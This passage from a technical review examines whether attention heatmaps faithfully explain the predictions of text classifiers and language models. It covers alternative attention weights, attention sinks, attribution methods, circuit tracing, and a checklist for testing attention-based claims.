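- penalizing the squared distance between the two
- training the encoder to predict masked words as well as the class

None of these guarantees that the weights will matter more. If the word vector is attached, the output layer can still use only the mixed part. A strong enough distance penalty would remove all mixing, but the model would then lose the context. Predicting masked words encourages the encoder to keep information about individual words, yet it also requires information about the surrounding text.

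Trained adversaries generally did worse with the masked-word encoders, which is the best evidence that there are fewer alternative attention weights, but the paper draws few conclusions from that experiment.

*SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sought stability instead, in response to evidence that heatmaps and predictions can change with the random seed or after small changes to the text. In one example, a classifier with ordinary attention was 99.9 percent confident that "This film is just plain horrible" was negative, but called it positive after two of the words were replaced with "movie" and "terrible". With SEAT's method, the prediction stayed negative.

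SEAT replaces a model's attention weights with new ones that should meet three conditions:

1. The prediction stays close to the one from the original weights.
2. The tokens with the largest weights are mostly the same as before.
3. Any change to the new weights up to a size $R$ has little effect on the prediction.

Under the third condition, more alternative weights are better. Hu and colleagues want $R$ to be as large as possible, and their ideal is an infinite $R$ with no change in the prediction. Every set of weights would then give the same output, so the prediction would provide no reason to prefer one heatmap to another.

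Their definition also leaves the hidden states and the output layer unchanged, so in a two-class classifier a given change in the weights moves the score by the same amount whatever the starting weights are. New weights can make the probability more stable only by moving the score to where $\sigma$ is flatter. For example, a drop of 1.6 in the score lowers the probability by 0.17 if the score starts at 2.8, but by only 0.09 if it starts at 3.6. The greater stability would come from greater confidence and would not mean that the weights were more informative.

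Hu and colleagues also state that the new weights must equal the original ones if the two predictions are identical. The review "brilliant funny film" is a counterexample. Their method therefore needs the second condition to select a heatmap that resembles the original from the many that would preserve the prediction. They report that SEAT was more stable than the other methods they tested, with almost no loss of accuracy. A heatmap that changes little with a different random seed or when a synonym replaces a word is useful, but its stability does not show that the prediction depends on it.

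*Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2021) also favours stability, adding a worst-case disturbance to the attention scores and training the model to keep its prediction the same. The encoder and output layer can adapt, for instance by bringing the polarity scores closer together. If they do, more sets of weights will give nearly the same prediction.

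Other methods are designed to produce heatmaps that people find convincing. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) compares heatmaps for pairs of sentences with a reference highlighting, at several strengths of regularization. When many sets of weights give nearly the same prediction, training can move a heatmap towards the words people would choose while losing little accuracy. A closer match with human choices could therefore result from non-identifiability, and the less convincing heatmaps would still be compatible with nearly the same prediction.

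## What alternative weights do and do not show about explanation

For many texts, a classifier would make nearly the same prediction with very different attention weights. It takes further premises to conclude that its heatmaps do not explain its predictions. Jain and Wallace do not number their steps, but their argument runs roughly like this:

1. If a heatmap explains a prediction, the model made the prediction because of the tokens with large weights.
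2. If the model made the prediction because of those tokens, very different weights would have changed it.
3. On many texts, very different weights would not have changed the prediction.
4. So on those texts, the heatmap does not explain the prediction.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Premises 1 and 2 together amount to the exclusivity premise. The measurements support premise 3 for many single-text classifiers, but not for discharge summaries of patients with diabetes. They support it much less for question answering. Someone who accepts the measurements can still reject the conclusion by using "explains" in another sense or by denying that a cause must be irreplaceable.

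### What "explains" means

Jain and Wallace ask whether the highlighted words were responsible for the output, so for them premise 1 is close to a definition. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers instead count any plausible reconstruction of a decision as an explanation, much as people give sensible reasons for past actions without knowing what happened in their brains. In that sense, a heatmap can explain a prediction even if the highlighted words did not cause it, and even if other heatmaps exist. The way to evaluate it is to ask people whether it is plausible, which Jain and Wallace did not do.

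An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. In their summary for AIhub, Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a system that forecasts rain because the god of thunder is angry. This explanation is implausible, but if the system really relied on it, its designers would need to know.

In another sense, a model is transparent to the extent that its parts correspond to things people can understand. Wiegreffe and Pinter think attention provides some of this transparency, because the weights are an easily understood record of how the model combined its hidden states. Finding alternative weights does not make that record less accurate.

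However, they accept that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement when asking which inputs were responsible. If a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, they write, analysing attention does not reveal how the model gets from inputs to outputs. The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest.

Bibal and colleagues trace much of the later debate to these differing definitions. In their account, Jain and Wallace considered only faithful explanations, while Wiegreffe and Pinter allowed that several plausible explanations might be about equally faithful. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who thought the debate premature because researchers had no good definition of explanation. Bibal and colleagues note that faithfulness cannot be the whole definition, since the most faithful explanation of a model would then be the model itself.

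### A review with two damning words

Suppose a classifier that encodes each word separately classifies the review "dreadful tedious film". "Dreadful" and "tedious" each have a polarity score of −6, "film" has a score of 0, and the attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, in word order. The review's score is the weighted sum, −5.4, which makes the probability that it is positive about 0.005. Swapping the weights of the two negative words gives the same prediction, although the JSD between the two sets of weights is 0.31.

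The model still seems to have classified the review as negative because of "dreadful", which supplied 4.8 of the 5.4 negative points. After the swap, another sufficient cause produces the same prediction. Similarly, if Anna's stone breaks a window a moment before Ben's would have hit it, the window broke because of Anna's stone, even though it would have broken without her. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general principle about causes.

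Two words can share responsibility for a prediction, and each can be enough without the other, although Jain and Wallace write of their film review example that "both waste and was cannot simultaneously be responsible". The example is persuasive because "was" expresses no judgement, so a heatmap that highlights it seems implausible. But the hidden state at each word also reflects the surrounding words, so the two heatmaps might highlight the same evidence at different positions.

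Premise 2 also does not specify which different weights it covers. If the extra weight on "dreadful" moves to "film" instead of "tedious", the probability of a positive review rises from 0.005 to 0.23. The prediction therefore depended on the model attending to "dreadful" rather than "film", though attending to "tedious" would have served equally well. Finding one very different set of weights that gives the same prediction refutes the claim that all such sets would change it, but not the claim that most would.

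A defender of attention could therefore weaken premise 2 to the claim that if the highlighted tokens were responsible, moving their weight to irrelevant tokens would change the prediction. This handles both the review and the broken window examples. But an investigator must know which tokens are irrelevant before running the test, and people look at heatmaps to find that out.

### An explanation or every explanation

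Wiegreffe and Pinter object, under the heading "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", that attention weights provide "an explanation; not the explanation". The trained model computed one particular set of weights, and the explanation they provide is not false or meaningless just because another exists.

In the revised version of their paper, Jain and Wallace had considered that attention might give a sufficient explanation, which identifies enough evidence for the prediction, without giving an exhaustive one, which identifies all of it. They maintain that a model should highlight all plausible explanations when several exist, but they accept that a sufficient one may satisfy others. For example, an exhaustive heatmap of "dreadful tedious film" would highlight both "dreadful" and "tedious".

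Whether a sufficient explanation is good enough depends on its use. In their AIhub article, Wiegreffe and Pinter describe a system that reads a prisoner's court documents and arrest record and recommends whether to grant bail. Suppose the file contains a long arrest record and a word that indicates the prisoner's race, and either one alone would lead the system to recommend refusal. A heatmap that highlights only the arrest record identifies sufficient evidence for the recommendation, but an auditor looking for racial bias would need the exhaustive explanation.

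Attention weights are badly suited to giving an explanation. They sum to one, so if a review contains 20 equally negative words, a model that weights them equally can give each at most 0.05. Equal weights also do not show whether each token is sufficient on its own or whether the prediction requires them together. Suppose a classifier sorts news into sport, law and business, and gives "club" and "merger" half the weight each. If both words have scores of 0, 3 and 0 for the three topics, either one alone would lead to "law". If "club" has scores of 4, 3 and 0 and "merger" has scores of 0, 3 and 4, then "club" alone would lead to "sport" and "merger" alone to "business". Only their average, with scores of 2, 3 and 2, leads to "law", but the heatmap is the same as in the first case.

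Jain and Wallace see more promise in hard attention, where the model selects a small subset of the input and predicts from that subset alone. They describe the selected words as responsible for the output by construction. But such a model might select only "dreadful" when "tedious" would have supported the same prediction equally well. The explanation would then be sufficient but not exclusive, so the methods Jain and Wallace recommend can fail the test they themselves apply to ordinary attention. Hard attention does guarantee that words outside the subset did not enter the final computation, although they may have influenced which words the model selected.

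### Which claims the alternatives threaten

People use heatmaps to support several different claims, and the existence of alternative weights is relevant to only some of them. The table uses the hostile film review as its example, where the heatmap highlights "waste" and the search found weights that favour "was".

| Claim | What the alternative weights imply |
|---|---|
| The model gave the hidden state at "waste" a large weight | Nothing, since anyone can read the weight off the model |
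| People find the highlighted word convincing | Nothing, since this depends on the readers |
| The prediction would have changed if the model had attended elsewhere | False for at least one very different set of weights |
| Only the hidden state at "waste" could have supported the prediction | False |
| The word "waste" was responsible for the prediction | Unproven, but not refuted |

Showing that a word was responsible for a prediction requires evidence beyond the attention heatmap, even when nobody has looked for alternative weights. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, the heatmaps showed the weights the models had computed, but they still misled readers about which words the predictions depended on.

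According to Bibal and colleagues, Grimsley and colleagues object more broadly that attention weights alone can never be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model. This goes too far, since changing only the weights, as Jain and Wallace did, is a well-defined causal experiment on the last step of the computation. The experiment does not show what would have made the model attend differently, which is the basis of the objection to detaching weights from the model. Grimsley and colleagues propose non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones. The null-space theorem might be an example, because it explains why a prediction is stable without identifying what caused it.

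### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

The argument from alternatives leads to a yes-or-no verdict on whether a heatmap explains a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think such verdicts are unproductive. An explanation simplifies a model and so loses information, which means it will always differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs. Researchers who look for a counter-example to a method should therefore expect to find one. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure whether a method is faithful enough to be useful.

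They suggest measuring this across models and tasks, since attention might be faithful enough for one task and not for another. They also suggest measuring it across inputs, so that a user can rely on a method for some texts even if it fails on others. The results on attention already vary in both ways, by task and, for the diabetes summaries, by class.

Their complaint applies only partly to Jain and Wallace, who counted how often very different weights exist rather than relying on a few texts. Jain and Wallace also proposed using the largest JSD from their search as a graded measure of how reliable attention weights are as explanations. But this measures exclusivity. With a tolerance of 0.01, it would be 0.53 for "dreadful tedious film", out of a possible 0.69, because all the weight can go to "tedious". The original heatmap would appear unreliable because the review contains two strongly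 negative words, even though it correctly identifies the one that contributed most.

Jacovi and Goldberg leave the formal definition of graded faithfulness as a challenge for the field. In 2022, Bibal and colleagues still considered it an open question how to evaluate faithfulness.

Part of the difficulty lies in heatmaps themselves. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers who treat heatmaps as faithful assume that different parts of the input contribute independently. That assumption fails in the two-word review. Deleting "dreadful" from "dreadful tedious film" leaves the probability of a positive review at 0.05, but deleting it from "dreadful film" raises the probability from 0.005 to 0.5. No single number for "dreadful" can express both effects, whether it comes from attention or another method.

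### Whether other attribution methods agree

Attention is one of many ways to assign importance to words. Attribution methods such as gradients, LIME and SHAP instead estimate how the prediction changes with the input. Bastings and Filippova, whom Bibal and colleagues cite, ask why anyone should debate attention when these methods exist. Bibal and colleagues answer that the model computes attention weights anyway, so it would be useful if they also served as explanations, and that the debate has prompted work on making them more faithful.

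Some of these methods avoid the problem of alternative weights. If an investigator scores each word by deleting it and rerunning the model, the scores depend only on the model's predictions, so two models that make the same predictions on every text get the same scores even if their attention weights differ. For the same reason, the investigator cannot learn anything from these scores about the computation inside the model.

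They are also unique only once the investigator defines what it means for a word to be absent. In the review "brilliant funny film", the words have polarity scores of 4, 2 and 0 and weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which give the review a score of 2.8. The table shows how much each word adds to that score under three definitions of absence.

| Word | Its polarity score becomes 0 | Its polarity score becomes 2 | It is deleted and the other weights are rescaled |
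|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| "funny" | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| "film" | 0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

"Funny" counts for the positive prediction, has no effect on it or counts against it, depending on the definition. All three columns are calculated correctly for the same model, text and weights. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that changing the baseline, the value that replaces a missing feature, can make a relevant feature irrelevant.

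Such disagreements are common in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and eight predictive models and found that their explanations often differed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84 percent said they encountered the problem in their daily work, and they seemed to have no principled way of resolving it. Bibal and colleagues report that Neely and colleagues found a similar pattern on text, where attention agreed only slightly with five other methods and those five agreed only slightly with one another.

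*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many reported disagreements between attribution methods are not evidence against any of them. Two methods can meaningfully disagree only if they are meant to compute the same quantity, with the same baseline and the same way of altering the input. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, estimates a feature's average effect across many combinations of present and absent features, so we should expect them to differ sometimes. The paper also cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of desirable properties, including that the scores add up to the quantity they explain. Better methods will therefore not remove every disagreement.

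This weakens Jain and Wallace's other main argument, that attention correlates poorly with gradients and with the effect of removing words. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that part of the paper convincing, but Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use agreement between methods as a test. A low correlation shows that attention weights are a poor substitute for gradients, but not which of the two, if either, identifies the words responsible for a prediction.

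### Whether circuits are unique

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain a network by working out what algorithm it runs and which of its parts run it. Researchers can inspect every parameter and internal value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this access leads to a unique explanation, using networks small enough to check the possible explanations one by one.

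Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They searched for explanations using two common strategies in the field.

In one approach, they searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly when the rest is removed. They found 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

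One neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 1.5. Either reading is acceptable as long as the rest of the circuit has a reading consistent with it.

In the other approach, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could implement it. They tested each match by changing the neurons' activations and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two of the possible algorithms for XOR, and the network passed the test for both, with 159 different ways of matching gates to neurons.

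As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. These are undercounts, because the larger searches skipped the denser circuits. No network had exactly one circuit reading.

Some of these explanations conflict less sharply than the totals suggest. Like the two damning words, two circuits can each be sufficient, since each can compute XOR on its own. They conflict only if each is supposed to be the mechanism behind the output. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible when they propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different places, a stricter standard than Wiegreffe and Pinter apply to attention.

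Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. They also consider no longer requiring a unique explanation, and instead judging explanations by whether they help people predict and control a model. Physicists work with both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

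It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers, but those layers had only three neurons each. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. One possible reason is that larger models have more to learn. In their experiments, networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, and the number fell as gates were added, up to four. A language model has far more to learn, but it also has far more neurons, and adding neurons in these experiments increased the number of valid explanations.

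## Using attention to explain current language models

A single-layer classifier produces one heatmap per text. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so it produces 672 heatmaps. For a 512-token text, these contain about 88 million attention weights.

Averaging the heads' attention heatmaps into one can hide what each head does. Suppose two heads each give "waste" a weight of 0.9, and one raises the score of a possible next word by 2 while the other lowers it by 2. The average heatmap highlights "waste", although the two heads' effects on that score cancel out.

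A single head's heatmap can mislead because information often moves in several steps. A head in one layer may copy information about "waste" to the position of "time", and a head in the next layer may then attend to "time". The second head's heatmap highlights "time", although the information came from "waste". Residual connections also carry information past the heads, which attention weights don't show.

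### Attention sinks

In many language models, attention heads put much of their weight on the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines an attention sink as a token that gets a large attention weight but contributes little to the meaning or the task. It reports that the first token often has the largest weight in 98 percent of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

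The usual explanation is that the softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, even if the text contains nothing relevant to that head. If most of the weight goes to a token with a short value vector, the head adds little to the model's computation.

Sinks need not be at the start. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in the translation model NLLB-200, they are punctuation marks and the tags that name the language, and recommends filtering them out before any analysis that uses attention weights. Filtering makes a heatmap easier to read, but it can also make an almost inactive head appear to focus on one word. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.95 and "waste" 0.04, hiding the first token and rescaling the rest raises the weight of "waste" to 0.80.

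Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure instead how far each token's weighted value vector points in the direction of the output. For a head with output $o$, the contribution of token $j$ is

$$c_j = \frac{\alpha_j \, (v_j \cdot o)}{\|o\|^2}.$$

The contributions sum to one, but some can be negative. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and "brilliant" a weight of 0.2, and their values are the single numbers −0.5 and 4. The output is −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4, so the contributions are −1 and 2. The first token has most of the weight, but it cancels half of what "brilliant" adds.

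To compare this measure with raw attention weights, Cunningham and Cirone used four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. If a ranking is good, removing its top tokens should harm prediction much more than removing its bottom tokens. Contribution weights did best at every removal rate, and raw attention weights did worst. The researchers did not remove sinks, so the raw weights ranked even the other tokens poorly.

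They also found that the first token's value vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens, and they conclude that sinks actively suppress information. Earlier work had described sinks as passive stores for spare attention. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites another analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the output. Discarding the sink as noise may therefore remove part of the explanation.

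The direction of the sink's value vector also affects whether its weight can move elsewhere. If the sink's vector has a negative dot product with every other value vector, it also has one with any mixture of them. Its dot product with itself is positive, so no mixture of the others can equal it, and the sink is a corner of the convex hull. When the sink has nearly all the weight, keeping the head's output the same therefore limits how much of that weight can move. In a long text, the small remainder can still shift freely among the other tokens, and a reader sees only this remainder after filtering.

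Contribution weights are also non-identifiable. If the words in "brilliant funny film" have values of 4, 2 and 0, attention weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give contributions of 0.86, 0.14 and 0. Attention weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 give the same output, but the contributions change to 0.57, 0.43 and 0. Effective attention is the same for both sets of attention weights.

### Agreement and validity

Since several measures can describe the same output, researchers need a way to test them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call a method that assigns importance scores faithful if it meets two conditions for a stated family of interventions:

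- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each intervention. If the output changes by $\Delta$ and the scores predict a change of $\hat{\Delta}$, then $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}|$ must not exceed a chosen tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered the altered inputs or internal states that the interventions produce.

An attention heatmap alone can't be used to predict the effect of an intervention. That requires an added assumption, such as that removing a token changes the output in proportion to its attention weight. This assumption fails for "brilliant funny film", where "funny" and "film" have equal weights but removing "film" changes the score more.

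The family of interventions matters as much as the tolerance. In "dreadful tedious film", where the attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, removing "dreadful" raises the score by 2.4 and removing "tedious" raises it by less than 0.1. Scores based on these two removals exactly match the effect of removing either word alone. Adding them gives a predicted rise of about 2.5 for removing both words, but the actual rise is 5.4.

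Validity rules out tests in which the model merely reacts to unfamiliar input. Ordinary language models are not trained with value vectors set to zero, so Cunningham and Cirone's removals do not meet this condition. The damage they measured might partly reflect the unfamiliar input.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that trained a model, Steerling-8B, to meet both conditions. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked tokens, so an input with a masked word resembles its training data. The company has an interest in a definition that favours this design, but the two conditions also expose real weaknesses in tests of other models.

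Tests on altered texts can rule out some alternative attention weights, but scores based on masking cannot distinguish two models that give the same output on every masked version of a text.

### Moving attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether directing more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation changes a model's behaviour. Some researchers believe these tokens help models retain context. Dangal and Shakya added a constant of up to 2 to the tokens' attention scores before the softmax, in every head and layer of four models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters.

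With the largest constant, the average attention weight on these function words rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These are relative increases of 16 and 24 percent, but absolute increases of 0.0018 and 0.0027. Dangal and Shakya measured this only for tokens five positions back. The starting value for OPT-1.3B equals the average they report for all tokens at that distance, so the figures may not isolate the function words.

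| Model | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.6 points better at 10–30 tokens, 0.3 points worse at 40–90 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Up to 5 points worse, from only two runs |

Dangal and Shakya report "degradation" in points but do not define the behavioural measure for this experiment. LLaMA-3.2-3B degraded most with the smallest constant they added, 0.1, which suggests that noise played a part.

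They conclude that function words contribute through the computation in their hidden states, not through the attention they receive. In a transformer, though, a hidden state can influence later positions only if some attention head gives it weight. The results fit a narrower conclusion, that these tokens already receive enough attention and a uniform increase does not help. A uniform increase also fails the validity condition, because no model was trained with it.

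Their second argument compares how fast attention falls with distance and how well each model retrieves a name from one of several similar facts. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84.0 percent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 percent. Attention had fallen by 82 percent in OPT and by 90 percent in LLaMA. The model whose attention fell less therefore retrieved the right name more often, although Dangal and Shakya describe the result as the opposite of what one would expect from attention. GPT-2, where attention fell most, did worst.

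Changes within each model are better evidence for their view. In both larger models, retrieval improved as the distance grew, although average attention fell. The spacing between the facts grew too, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

### Switching heads off

Other researchers intervene on whole heads, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews their work. In one early study, Michel and colleagues set the output of each of BERT's 144 heads to zero in turn and found that most contributed little to performance. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not always the most important. Voita and colleagues found that heads which attended strongly to neighbouring tokens were among the least important, while some heads with lower average weights were essential for rare words.

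Switching off one attention head may not reveal its importance if another head does the same job. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found that language models often contain backup paths for the same function. Later heads may also behave differently once a head is switched off.

Zeroing a head's output can produce internal states that never occur in normal use. Some researchers therefore replace the output with its average over a dataset. This reduces the problem but may not eliminate it, since the average may also be a vector that the head never produces.

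Switching off an attention head removes its output vector, so the result is the same for any attention weights that produce that vector. The result therefore does not show which tokens the head used. Kadem and Zheng report that researchers have suppressed toxic outputs by altering selected heads. This is evidence that those heads affect toxicity, but it does not test whether their attention heatmaps are accurate.

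### Learning which heads to use

Attention weights may still help to predict the effect of removing part of a text, if someone first works out which heads are informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do this with a method they call AT2. It gives each source, such as a sentence or a token in the prompt, the score

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, a_{\ell h}(i),$$

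where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source $i$, averaged over the generated tokens. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ determines how much that head counts.

The method learns the coefficients in three steps:

1. Take a prompt and the model's response, and hide a random half of the sources from every head.
2. Measure how much less likely the original response becomes, and repeat with other random halves.
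3. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible sources correlate well with these measurements across many examples.

Training on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model. Explaining a new response then takes less than half the time of one run. Methods that learn from removals separately for every response need at least 32 runs to do comparably well.

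Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. It performed about as well as a method that learns from many removals for each response. Averaging attention across all heads did worse on every model and very poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, where Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a player's field goals, a head in layer 19 attends to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two other heads attend to apparently unrelated words.

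Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so some heads seem to be informative across many kinds of text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to image regions.

AT2 only partly meets the agreement condition. Its training rewards correlation, which stays the same if all the scores double, so the scores predict which removals matter more but not how large the effects will be. The language models were also not trained with random tokens hidden from every head.

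Alternative weights would change AT2's scores even if they left every head's output the same, because the formula uses the weights directly. The scores are still useful because AT2 uses the weights that the trained model computes, and the experiments show that these help predict the effects of removals. That evidence would not apply to alternative weights substituted by hand, so an investigator who used them would have to test the scores again.

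### Attribution graphs

When a language model reasons in several steps, part of the prompt may influence the answer through text the model has already generated. Walker and Ewetz (2025) trace this indirect influence in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. They use an existing attribution method to score how much each earlier token influenced each generated token, replace negative scores with zero, and rescale the rest to sum to one. These scores become the edge weights of a graph, and multiplying them along each path gives the indirect influence.

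Suppose a prompt contains facts A and B. The model first writes an intermediate step, on which A has an influence of 0.9 and B has 0.1. It then writes its answer, on which the step has a direct influence of 0.8 and each fact has 0.1. A and B look equally important if we count only their direct influence on the answer. If we also count their influence through the intermediate step, A has a total of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and B has 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

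Walker and Ewetz tested the graphs on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The graphs outperformed five methods that count only direct influence, with average gains of up to 40 percent. Walker and Ewetz present the graphs as a simplified picture of influence, not a description of the model's internal computation.

Dropping negative scores is a considerable simplification. In "brilliant funny film", deleting the words one at a time gives only "brilliant" a positive score, so it would get all the credit. The graph would not show that the other words lowered the score.

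Alternative weights produce different edges in the graph if the scores are attention weights, but if the scores come from removing tokens and rerunning the model, the graph depends only on the model's behaviour.

### Circuit tracing with fixed attention

Anthropic's circuit tracing also produces attribution graphs, but their nodes are features inside the model. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors that researchers can often label with a concept, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces the model's MLP layers with a more interpretable network that imitates them, and holds the attention weights fixed at the values the model computed for the prompt. Features then influence each other linearly, so the graph can break that influence into separate contributions.

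A graph built with fixed attention weights doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but this shows only that the model attended to "Sally". In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

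Their follow-up explains the scores that produce the weights. A score is the product of two token vectors and the head's score matrix $A$. If each token vector is a sum of feature directions $d_a$ with strengths $f_a$ for the attending token and $g_b$ for the attended token, the score becomes

$$s = \sum_{a} \sum_{b} f_a \, g_b \; d_a A d_b^\top,$$

plus terms for constants and for whatever the features miss. Each term shows how much one pair of features adds to the score. In the "Sally" example, the important heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

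Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at the first "Sally", but only where the selected heads compute their scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of all heads. When they froze the attention weights of the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

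In another prompt, the model has to answer whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour is correct, and others when it is wrong. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' scores shifted their attention and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". Dangal and Shakya's uniform increase had little effect, whereas this intervention changed particular heads in the direction the explanation predicted. This result is stronger evidence that attention can determine an answer, although it comes from a few chosen prompts in one model.

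The banana example also shows when a graph with fixed attention can fail the agreement condition. Changing a feature may change the attention weights, and a graph that treats them as constants cannot predict the resulting effect. The follow-up helps identify such cases, but it explains attention scores rather than weights. A token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which of those tokens are important.

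Alternative weights would change the original graph, because the part of an edge that a head carries is proportional to the head's attention weight on the source token. If different weights gave the same head output, the later feature would receive the same total from that head, but the graph would divide it differently among the source tokens. The follow-up traces the weights to the features that produced them. This makes arbitrary substitutions harder to defend, since weights inserted by hand would have no such origin in the model.

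More recent methods also try to explain why heads attend where they do. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces the signals behind each head's attention from a single run, without a replacement model.

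### Checking an attention-based claim

Suppose a heatmap highlights one sentence of a contract, and someone claims that a language model's answer relied on it. An investigator could check the claim as follows:

1. **State what should change.** "The model attended to this sentence" needs only the heatmap. "The model would have answered differently without it" predicts the result of an experiment. Record the head, the layer and the expected change before running anything.
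2. **Look beyond the weights.** Identify any attention sinks and compute the contribution of each token to the head's output. If the heatmap is an average, check whether a few heads dominate it or cancel out.
3. **Search for alternative weights.** If very different weights give the same output, drop any claim that the model had to attend to this sentence.
4. **Remove the sentence and rerun the model.** A contract with a missing sentence is closer to ordinary training text than one with internal vectors set to zero. Remove other sentences of similar length for comparison.
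5. **Test for backups.** Remove the sentence together with others that contain the same information. If the claim concerns a head, switch off similar heads with it, and compare the results with and without freezing the rest.
6. **Repeat the test on other texts.** For a claim about a type of model or task, also compare several training runs and, where retraining is practical, a version with equal attention weights.
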